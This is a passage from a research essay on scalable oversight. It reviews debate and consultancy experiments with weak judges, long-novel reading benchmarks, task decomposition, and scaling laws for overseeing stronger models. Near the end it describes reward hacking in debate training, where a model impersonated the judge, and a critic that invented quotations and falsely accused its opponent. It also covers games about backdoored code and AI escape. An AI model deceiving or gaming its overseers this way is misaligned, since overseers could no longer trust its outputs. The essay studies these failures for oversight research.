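| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, hidden text | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
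| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate also made no significant difference on the task with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could attempt. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most relevant judges for oversight, because they are weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. For those two judges, debate had a small benefit or none on tasks without a hidden text. On tasks with a hidden text, all four judges did best when the researchers gave them the text.

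Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of text-only task, but consultancy is a weak competitor when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, where the consultant defends the answer it believes. On the tasks with a hidden text, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 88%. Judges in open consultancy were more accurate than judges in debates where one side had chosen its answer in the same way, but they were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Judges in the debates caught many more of the wrong choices, which is what an overseer would most want.

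The contrast between the two groups of tasks is suggestive, but hiding a text isn't the only difference between them. A model judge already knows a good deal about exam subjects, so it has less to gain from any help. Even the two versions of GPQA differ in what the debaters can draw on. They can quote an expert's explanation in one version but have only their own knowledge in the other, and that knowledge may be wrong or may not settle the question.

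### Finding the evidence and checking it

These results have led several researchers to a more modest explanation of the debate experiments, in which debate helps by giving the judge a few crucial sentences from a story the judge can't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes from the earlier work that some of debate's gains come from retrieving evidence rather than from better verification. A search engine can also retrieve evidence, but that doesn't make it a way to supervise a superhuman system.

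Khan and colleagues' other experiments support this reading. The model judge did better when it saw only the quotations from each side than when it saw both quotations and arguments. It did worse with the arguments and no verified quotations. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and more rounds didn't help. Both debaters write their opening speeches at the same time, so neither could have pointed out a flaw in the other's speech by the end of round one. Kenton and colleagues also conclude that on QuALITY, most of the benefit to the judge probably comes from the verified quotations, and pointing out an opponent's mistakes may help little. People may judge in a similar way, since 81% of the 16 human judges who filled in Khan and colleagues' feedback form said they relied mostly on the quotations.

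Accuracy alone can't settle how much of the gain is retrieval. Suppose that a judge who gets the decisive passage is right 92.5% of the time, like a careful reader, and otherwise guesses. If the passage turns up in 80% of debates, the judge's accuracy is

0.80 × 92.5% + 0.20 × 50% = 84%,

which is exactly what Michael and colleagues found for human debate. On this account the debaters are a delivery service. But the judge would also score 84% if the passage turned up every time and a clever opponent sometimes talked the judge out of it. Improving the search for quotations would help in the former case and do nothing in the latter.

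The amount of evidence judges saw gives a good reason to doubt the deflationary reading. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were ten points more accurate after a debate. More quotation evidently wasn't enough. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still leave out the one sentence that would show their answer is wrong. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of theirs. A debater, by contrast, has a strong incentive to quote the sentence that the other side left out.

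Getting honest evidence out of someone who may be hiding it is itself an oversight problem. Suppose an AI agent has worked overnight and left a log of a million words, and its overseer wants to know whether it deleted any customer records. The overseer could understand the relevant line but has no time to find it, and the agent may hide it. A second system that has read the same log and gains by contradicting the first would be useful even if it only quoted the log. I think this is what the hidden-story experiments test, and it is worth testing.

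The reply would be more convincing if debate had beaten an ordinary search. These studies compare debate with consultancy, no help, and the complete text, but not with a neutral program that picks out 900 words relevant to the question for the judge. In Jayraj and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored 86.4% from 2,000 tokens of extracts, which suggests that such a baseline could be strong, though GPT-4o is a later model and their questions were easier on average. If search did as well as debate on QuALITY, debate might still have an advantage on questions where the judge doesn't know what to search for, but researchers would have to show that it does.

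Rebuttal may also matter more in debates between people than between models. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong answer, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could respond to the other. In 46% of these wrong-answer debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. Judges who allow more rounds and better debaters could fix these problems.

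The most direct test of checking would compare a judge who has both the story and the debate with a judge who has only the story. The 2022 studies came closest to this and found no benefit, but their readers were hurried and their written arguments allowed at most one reply. A current model acting as the judge would have little room to improve. GPT-4 Turbo already scored 92.5% when given the story, so a debate could add at most 7.5 points, and some of those points are for questions with doubtful answers.

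Even the retrieval half of the result depends on quotations the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer is true, and a judge without the story could not tell. A simple text comparison can verify a quotation from a story, and the judge can usually understand what it says. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, notes that hiding information leaves the judge's ability to reason intact. Hiding a story therefore tests whether the right sentence reaches a judge who can understand it. In a medical or mathematical dispute, the judge may not understand the evidence even when it is quoted.

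## Replacing short stories with novels

Hiding a story, or limiting how much of it a worker may read, keeps a question hard only while the experimenter enforces the restriction. A longer text may be hard without such rules. A novel of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens, 25 times as many as an average QuALITY story. Since 2024, several groups have collected questions about whole novels.

Novels are harder for models than short stories, but the two differ in several ways at once. A novel has more tokens, the evidence for an answer can be further apart, and the reader has more people, places and events to keep track of. It matters which of these differences makes novels harder, since a question that is hard only because the text is long may be easy to divide among ten workers.

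### True and false claims about new novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoCha, a collection of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, 63 of which were published in 2023 or 2024. People who had recently read the novels wrote the pairs. One claim in each pair is true, and the other differs only in some false detail. The novels average 127,000 tokens, and the longest has 336,000.

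One example on the NoCha website is a pair of claims about *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character called Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, while in the false claim she can. She fails because the supposed key is actually a cure for a poison.

The model reads the whole book and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25% and calling every claim true scores zero. GPT-4o scored highest, getting 55.8% of the pairs right among books that fit in its context window. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4%, and no open-weight model did better than guessing.

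When each claim was counted separately, people who had read the same books agreed with 97.4% of the labels in a sample. By the same count, GPT-4o was right about 76.7% of the claims, so it trailed human readers by about 21 points, half the difference between the two headline figures.

### More tokens

Suppose the story about Korvin and the horrible frown were printed in an anthology with 24 others. The anthology would be as long as a novel, but the question would still depend on the same two passages, 1,400 words apart. A model that found them would have the same reasoning left to do as before. If 25 workers each read one story, 24 would have nothing relevant to report.

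Karpinska and colleagues ran a version of this experiment using the four short story collections among their books. They tested the same claims with only the relevant story and with the entire collection, about 129,000 tokens. Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower with the entire collection. GPT-4o's score dropped less, and the scores of two Gemini models dropped relatively little.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) also found that irrelevant length lowers performance. It tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. As the inputs grew longer, performance fell by 13.9% to 85%, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question.

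So extra tokens can make a question harder for a particular model. But this difficulty depends more on the model than on the question, and a developer can remove it without making the model better at interpreting details such as a character's frown. At least one developer had largely removed it by 2025. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on novels of up to a million tokens. GPT-4.1 did worse as the novels got longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed about the same.

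The best way to isolate the effect of length is to ask the same question about shorter and longer versions of the same text. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Fiction.liveBench does this with 30 stories from a website for amateur writers. The shortest version of each story keeps little more than the key details, and the longest is the original. The benchmark has only 36 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

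### Evidence spread across the book

For 121 of the pairs, Karpinska and colleagues asked annotators how much of the book a reader would need to read to check them. They also compared models reading the whole book with GPT-4o reading only extracts, which software picked by matching words in the claim.

| Evidence needed | Pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 extracts | GPT-4o, 50 extracts |
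|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 48 | 47.6% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 58 | 41.6% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

All these models received the same books, so the number of tokens can't explain the 18-point drop from the top row to the bottom. Spread-out evidence seems to make the task harder in itself. But the top row has only 15 pairs, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Claims about a whole book may also be harder to check because they are vaguer or subtler than claims about a sentence.

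*NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varies length and spread separately. It uses excerpts from 83 public-domain novels and 4,000 questions written by GPT-4o, each drawing on one to four paragraphs. The table shows average scores for seven models.

| What the model read | Answer in one paragraph | Answer in four paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the necessary paragraphs | 94.2% | 93.2% |
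| An excerpt of 64,000 tokens | 86.4% | 73.8% |
| An excerpt of 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 68.9% |

Doubling the length of the excerpt lowered scores by about 5 points. When the number of necessary paragraphs rose from one to four, scores fell by almost 13 points within an excerpt, but by only one point when the model saw just those paragraphs. The models were evidently able to combine four paragraphs, but had trouble finding all four in a long text or connecting them when they were far apart.

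The design made this result likely. Before the tests with long excerpts, Gupta and colleagues discarded every question that any of the seven models had answered incorrectly when given the right paragraphs. This is a sensible way to remove faulty questions, but it also removes ones that are hard to interpret. A question as puzzling as the one about the frown might have been discarded. The remaining questions should also be fairly easy to divide, because all the paragraphs behind a question share a keyword that each worker could search for.

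### More to keep track of

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 40 novels, ten in each of four length bands from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000. The models had to summarise the plot, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the models kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens.

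The results differ a lot by task. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1's summaries scored 0.80 for the shortest novels and 0.82 for the longest, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 0.75 to 0.30. No model scored above 0.27 for the characters' locations at any length, and GPT-4.1 scored only 0.09 on the longest novels. The models estimated the passage of time about as well from just the title and author as from the full text, so that task is a weak test of reading.

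These scores measure how closely each model's reading of a whole novel agreed with its combined answers from reading every chapter separately. Hamilton and colleagues used the combined answers as the standard because human answers for 40 novels would have been too expensive. If the two readings disagree about where a character is, either could be wrong, so the scores don't measure accuracy in the usual sense. For example, a model reading chapter 20 separately might not realise that "the captain" is someone who had a name in chapter 3.

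Novels set in invented worlds also seem to be harder for models. In NoCha, the six commercial models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical novels, 46.8% for contemporary ones and 38.8% for speculative fiction. Length doesn't explain this, since the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on what they already know about the real world, but have to learn the rules of an invented one from the book. A worker who got only the last tenth of a fantasy novel would miss most of those rules.

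*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,305 questions about 89 novels averaging over 200,000 tokens. When models had to write their own answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 62.3%, while people who knew the novels scored 90%. GPT-4 correctly answered 63.9% of the questions that depend on one part of the text but only 32.8% of those that depend on several.

More than half of the questions in that harder group ask how many times something happens. GPT-4 got 21.2% of these right, though it did not see all the evidence because Wang and colleagues cut off the ends of novels that were too long for its context window. But counting is one of the easiest jobs to divide. Ten workers can each count the occurrences in their own chapters, and an eleventh can add the totals. The workers might disagree about what counts as an occurrence, or miss one that straddles two chapters, but they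 wouldn't need to know much about each other's chapters.

A decomposition could therefore gain many points on NovelQA without helping with a question like the one about the frown. A low score for a whole-text reader measures only how hard the questions are for a single reader, which is different from how hard they are for a group that divides the text.

### How quickly the scores have risen

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (November 2026) report the newest scores in *MEMENTO*, a study of an agent that takes notes while it searches a book. For comparison, they also gave whole books to GPT-5.5 and to GLM-5.3, a large open model.

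| Collection | Best whole-text score at publication | GLM-5.3, 2026 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCha (2024) | 55.8% (GPT-4o) | – | – | 97.4% of single claims |
| NovelQA (2025) | 62.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 71.9% | 67.0% | 90% |
| NovelHopQA (2025) | 78.8% to 92.5% (o1), depending on length and number of paragraphs | 75.8% | 54.0% | – |
| SagaScale (2026) | 79.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 75.7% | 51.4% | – |

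NovelQA provides the best comparison over time. The gap to the human score has shrunk from about 28 points to 18, so the collection has lost roughly a third of its headroom. QuALITY lost almost all of its headroom between 2021 and 2023, so novels have stayed difficult for longer. The current headroom on NovelQA is probably smaller than 18 points, because models stronger than GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5 were available in late 2026. The human score is also a little uncertain, since it comes from 100 questions about five novels.

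The falling scores on NovelHopQA and SagaScale don't mean that models have got worse. Zhang and colleagues used entire books for NovelHopQA, whereas the original tests used excerpts. A question written from one paragraph may have more than one reasonable answer in a whole book. Their SagaScale sample had only 37 questions, so GLM-5.3's score has a standard error of 7 points. GPT-5.5 had a window of 232,000 tokens in these tests, which is shorter than the average English novel in SagaScale, and it answered at most 100 questions from each collection.

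Progress on NoCha is harder to judge. Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) report in *PRELUDE* that models have "largely conquered" the public part of the collection. That part consists of out-of-copyright classics, which probably appear many times in the models' training data, so success on them may not carry over to the new novels.

SagaScale left less room for improvement at its release than NoCha or NovelQA did at theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% when it read whole novels and 60.6% when it had to search them repeatedly for relevant passages. No model scored above 64.8% by searching. Most of the other models had context windows too small for most of the novels, and Du and colleagues counted each book that didn't fit as a failure. Among books that did fit, reading the whole text scored an average of 4.4 points higher than repeated searching.

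### Paying for readers

Reading a QuALITY text takes less than half an hour, but the labellers who judged GPT-3's book summaries needed over 12 hours per book. Karpinska and colleagues avoided paying for this time by recruiting people who had already read a suitable novel. They spent about $2,800 on the claims, or $42 per book. If they had also paid for 12 hours of reading at $18 an hour, the low end of what their annotators earned, each book would have cost another $216, making the claims about six times as expensive.

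Checking the answers requires another person who knows the book. Three to five people checked every question in QuALITY against the full text. In NoCha, second readers checked 152 of the 2,002 claims, although two of the researchers also reviewed every pair. Wang and colleagues spent about $3,500 and relied on English literature students, who chose novels they already knew. They also built half of their questions from templates aimed at weaknesses in the models they had tried, which may make the collection easier for models with different weaknesses.

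Du and colleagues used models in place of human readers. One model wrote questions from Wikipedia's plot summaries and matching passages from the novels, and another searched the web to confirm the answers. People inspected 100 of the questions and found 95 fully correct. The method is cheap and can cover hundreds of books. However, a plot summary mostly contains what most readers remember about a book, and is unlikely to include a detail that matters only because of another detail 300 pages later. NarrativeQA's summary-based questions had a similar weakness.

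### Books that models already know

Famous novels cause another problem, because a model may have memorized the plot or what critics have written about it. GPT-4 answered 34.3% of the NovelQA questions correctly without the books and 46.9% with them. When given four answer options, it scored 60.9% without the books. A study of decomposition on these novels could easily credit a worker's notes for answers that the coordinator could have given without them.

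Du and colleagues asked four strong models to answer each question without the book, and removed every question that any of them answered correctly. This was the main reason only 1,124 of their 11,584 questions remained. Afterwards no model could answer more than 11.7% from memory. But the filter works only for models that existed at the time, and because they have published the questions and answers, later models may have trained on them. NoCha's novels are no longer new either. Karpinska and colleagues planned to keep adding recent books, which means finding new readers each time.

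Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by using new material about old novels. Models wrote 795 short backstories for 40 characters in 13 novels, and people who had read the novels several times judged whether each backstory was consistent with the book. In one, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, goes to India and secretly studies an ancient medical text. The annotators judged that this contradicts the novel, partly because Faria never shows medical expertise in the book.

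If this question were divided among ten workers, each could truthfully report that Faria does nothing medical in their chapters, and the coordinator would have to draw a conclusion from those ten reports. Yu and colleagues found that 88% of the backstories need evidence from more than one part of the book.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an F1 of 65.1 on these backstories, averaged over the consistent and contradictory cases, and people scored 81.7. This gap doesn't measure how well a model reads a novel, because no model got a whole one. The models worked either from memory or from about 20,000 tokens of extracts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better from memory. The people were familiar with the books. A model given the whole text might close much of the gap. The human score also leaves considerable room for disagreement about the right answers.

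### Notes passed from one window to the next

The study by Zhang and colleagues is the closest of these to a decomposition experiment. Their agent, also called MEMENTO, never holds more than 20,000 tokens at once. It searches the book, reads short stretches and writes notes. When its window fills up, the system keeps only the question, the instructions, what the notes preserve and sometimes the most recent steps. Each new window is therefore rather like a new worker taking over from the last one, as in Ought's relay experiment with programming puzzles.

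The agent is built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On 4,708 questions from four collections, it scored 36.9% before training and 67.8% after. GLM-5.3 scored 74.3% when reading whole books. The agent's run cost $48, and GLM-5.3's cost $1,270.

The training mattered because capable models hardly used the notes. GPT-5.5 wrote none on a test set of 337 questions, and none of GLM-5.3's 12,000 trial runs contained notes that met the researchers' standards. On NovelHopQA, GLM-5.3 scored 75.8% with the whole book but only 43.4% as an agent. The trained agent, a far smaller model, scored 72.8% on the same questions, which shows that they can be answered from pieces of the book and that GLM-5.3 had not learned to work that way. On NovelQA, GLM-5.3 did about equally well either way, with 71.9% and 72.1%.

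Even so, neither model has all the scores needed to calculate the gap recovered. GLM-5.3 has a score for whole books and one for working in pieces, but none for a single limited window. Qwen3-8B has scores for limited windows but none for whole books, because its 40,000-token window is too small for at least nine-tenths of them. The limit is real for that model, and no one can say how much dividing the book lowered its score.

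*LongNovel* (August 2026) comes closer to oversight because the model has to check someone else's work. It gets 16,000 to 100,000 tokens of a book and must decide whether a summary of that text contains errors. Half of the 600 test summaries do. Some of the errors are mistakes that models made unprompted, and others are deliberate changes to details such as names, causes or the order of events. People wrote the reference chapter summaries, and two annotators compared 204 of the test summaries with the books.

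One of the methods tested in *LongNovel* divides the checking. Software cuts the summary into snippets of about 75 characters, matches each with 3,500 characters of the book, and accepts the summary only if every snippet passes. This could catch a wrong name, but a wrong cause might get through if the evidence against it is spread over several chapters. False alarms also add up. A summary of 1,000 English words has about 6,000 characters, or 80 snippets. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of accurate snippets, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject

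1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55%

of perfectly accurate summaries.

### What a sound experiment would need

A convincing study of decomposition with novels would need the same scores as one with short stories, including a score without any text, all from one model that can fit the entire book in its context. The question writers would need to read the whole book and mark where the evidence is, so that the researcher could separate counting questions from those that depend on connecting distant chapters. The team would also need some training or practice in writing notes.

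Such a study would need a lot of questions. GLM-5.3 scored 74.3% with whole books and 69.3% as an agent. To detect a difference of that size at two standard errors, with separate samples for the two methods, a researcher would need

(0.743 × 0.257 + 0.693 × 0.307) / 0.025² ≈ 650

questions for each method. Giving both methods the same questions would reduce the number somewhat, while the tendency of mistakes to cluster within a book would increase it. At 15 questions per book, 650 questions require 43 novels. With NoCha's rates of pay and 12 hours of paid reading per book, writing them would cost about $11,000, and a second reader for every book would bring the total to at least $20,000. That is affordable for a well-funded group, but it is a lot to pay for a collection that may lose its headroom or leak into training data within a few years.

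A debate experiment would be easier to set up, because each pair in NoCha already contains two opposing positions. Two debaters could each defend one claim before a judge who hasn't read the book. The judge would know that exactly one claim is true, so guessing would be right half the time instead of a quarter. Khan and colleagues limited transcripts to 900 words, which is about a sixth of a typical QuALITY story but less than 1% of an average NoCha novel.

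The length of the book would mainly affect the debaters. A dishonest debater would have far more sentences to quote out of context, and an honest one would have to know the book well enough to find the passages that rebut those quotes. Other groups can't simply borrow the NoCha collection, because Karpinska and colleagues are withholding most of it, both for copyright reasons and to keep the claims out of training data.

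## What imposed limits can show about superhuman tasks

A judge who hasn't read a novel could catch up in about 12 hours. Someone overseeing a superhuman AI system, one that can work out things no person can, might never catch up. Researchers who study the judge hope to learn something about the overseer, and their reasoning needs three assumptions:

1. The limited judge or worker stands to the expert roughly as people will stand to a superhuman system.
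2. The method works for a reason that doesn't depend on how the experimenter made the gap.
3. The gain lasts as the gap widens and as developers train the expert to win.

If someone gives the first assumption a 70% chance, and each of the others a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold, they should give the whole inference only about a 34% chance.

### Seeing the evidence and being able to use it

A judge who can't read the story might have to say why the alien expert's frown is so horrible. A debater could quote the sentence about the fifty-eight pointed teeth, and perhaps another that shows the expert belongs to the same species. The judge knows what teeth are and can imagine the frown, so the two quotations supply most of what the judge was missing.

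Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof has 129 pages, and specialists needed months to verify it, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). If two experts disagree about a step and one quotes it, a layperson can confirm that the line is on the page but can't tell who is right. Reading the whole proof wouldn't help much either, because the layperson lacks years of training.

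Like the judge of the frown, each capped worker can understand its own pages and lacks only the rest. But if people divided up a superhuman task, some of the pieces might be too hard for any of them, much as GPT-3 failed at word problems when it couldn't do the individual steps.

Some gaps are harder to classify. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave debaters, but not the judge, a calculator for school-level word problems. The judge could in principle redo the sums by hand, so it lacked speed and accuracy more than understanding. An overseer would be in a similar position if an AI system had run a week of simulations that the overseer could follow but not repeat.

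The analogy is therefore good for some kinds of oversight, such as when an overseer has no time to read a million-word log and so is very like the judge of a hidden story. It is poor for others, such as checking a superhuman proof.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

If debate helped only by giving the judge quotations, it should stop helping when the judge can see everything the debaters see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found mixed results on tasks of that kind. Elasky and colleagues have since tried to find out when debate helps a judge who has all the information.

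The experiment used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule and produce a grid that follows it. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A copy of the same model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model read the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

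The score was macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic / critic |
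|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

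Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, but remained significant. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge checked less than it did without a critic, tending to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

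The gains came mostly from rejecting bad solutions. With a critic, the three judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Rebuttals added nothing measurable, and judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

This is evidence that debate can do more than retrieve a hidden passage. It also suggests how a judge can benefit from an expert's skill without sharing it. A critic who finds an input on which a program fails can give it to the judge to try. Finding that input may take a lot of skill, while tracing what the program does with it may take much less. A debate about Wiles's proof would go better than I suggested above if every mistake could be exposed this easily, but there is no guarantee of that.

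For superhuman systems, only one of the two conditions is likely to hold. The critic will probably be far better than the human judge at spotting errors, but the judge may be unable to check what the critic says. None of the five pairings was like this, because both conditions held in three and both failed in two. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairings are few, and that they can't fully separate these conditions from the models' general ability.

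In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account that adds mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the result as a threshold of capability above which debate helps a judge. Gemini 3 Flash solved an eighth of its puzzles and benefited from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved over half of its programming problems and didn't, so the threshold can't simply be the share of problems a judge can solve. The difference may arise because a puzzle can be hard to solve but fairly easy to check once somebody has proposed a rule. If so, people may be above the threshold for some superhuman tasks and below it for others.

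### People judging unfamiliar facts

Researchers can also avoid hiding a text by asking people about things they don't know. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten obscure scientific and technological developments. About half of their human judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each judge chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

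Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In consultancy, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant.

The debates probably caused less than the full 16-point rise. These judges began below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because so many held false beliefs, and ended less than eight points above it. They also started ten points behind the consultancy group. If some of them were unsure and guessed again, their average would have risen towards 50% whatever they had read.

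The same procedure gave mixed results with models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not quite significant), and the small open model Gemma-3-4b fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so a debate could add little new information. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general beliefs, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% after it.

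Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information a judge lacks, and less when it has to change a judge's mind. If they are right, this experiment is closer to the hidden-story debates than it looks. The human judges lacked facts that an encyclopaedia could have supplied, although no passage was withheld from them. The questions were hard because the subject was unfamiliar, and few required several steps of reasoning.

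Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, obtained a similar result with 68 people judging claims about COVID-19. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which uses a single adviser, left it at about 60%. Here too the debaters brought evidence, taken from reference sources the researchers had given them. Judges whose first answer was correct kept it only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued against it.

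Persuasion remains a danger even when an opponent argues the other side. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved people's verdicts 8.6 points towards whichever side used them.

### Widening the gap

Most experiments test one or two sizes of capability gap between an overseer and the system it oversees, but a superhuman system could be much further ahead. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the chance of successful oversight changes with the size of the gap.

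They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has rating G at some game and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings this is 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play four games against each other and fitted lines relating a model's general rating to its rating in each game. The effect of general ability varied a good deal. Stronger models judged debates better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judges. In a game about hidden flaws in programs, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a flawed program that worked at all, but they didn't hide the flaws any better.

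Engels and colleagues then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one still. The process works only if every step succeeds. Suppose that an overseer and its target are evenly matched at some game, although the target is 400 points ahead in general ability, and that each general point is worth one point in the game. Overseeing the target in a single step then succeeds half the time. If a model halfway between them is added, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each of two steps and wins each with probability 76%, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, the advantage rises to 267 points and the probability of winning each step to 82%, but all three succeed only 56% of the time. Extra steps make each contest easier, but they help only until the added chances to fail outweigh that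 benefit.

Using the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
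| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three, but a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. All four rates fall further as the target gets stronger, and the rate for debate levels off at around 50%.

The exact numbers deserve little confidence, since they come from lines fitted to current models that deceived only because their prompts told them to. The general trend, that the gain shrinks as the gap grows, is more credible. A method that works across a small gap may do almost nothing across a large one, and an experiment with a single gap can't show how quickly the gain disappears.

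### Training the expert to win

The debaters in most of these studies were ordinary models following instructions. If developers use debate in training, the debaters will have thousands of chances to learn what convinces the judge. A model that learns to earn approval through the judge's mistakes, without doing the task better, is reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style mathematics. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded according to the judge's approval. In debate, one player, Alice, wrote a solution and a second, Bob, criticised it. The judge's votes divided the reward between them, so Bob gained whatever Alice lost. One model learned both roles. The researchers did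 not train the judge, and they used the correct answers only to evaluate the results.

In the baseline, accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. Alice had learned to add passages that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up after its peak.

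Peak accuracy was 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% with debate. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore made up

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of what the model lost by learning from a fallible judge. Here the judge could read the whole problem and the whole solution, and the debaters were training to win, so the result bears on superhuman oversight more directly than any hidden-story debate does.

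However, it depended on another imposed limit, a cap of 50 to 150 words on the criticism. Without the cap, Bob wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that without such measures, debate training will probably produce debaters who exploit the judge. They also point out that a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

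The debates got worse when the researchers further weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob now invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply helped a good deal, although she too began writing in capital letters and making accusations. Software could have caught the invented quotations, as it did in the hidden-story debates, but false claims about the mathematics are much harder to catch automatically.

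The gap was also modest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own, and the trained model about 75%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the two models have similar designs and training data, and that human oversight of superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways. They add that their experiment may be a fair imitation if each generation of models ends up judging the next.

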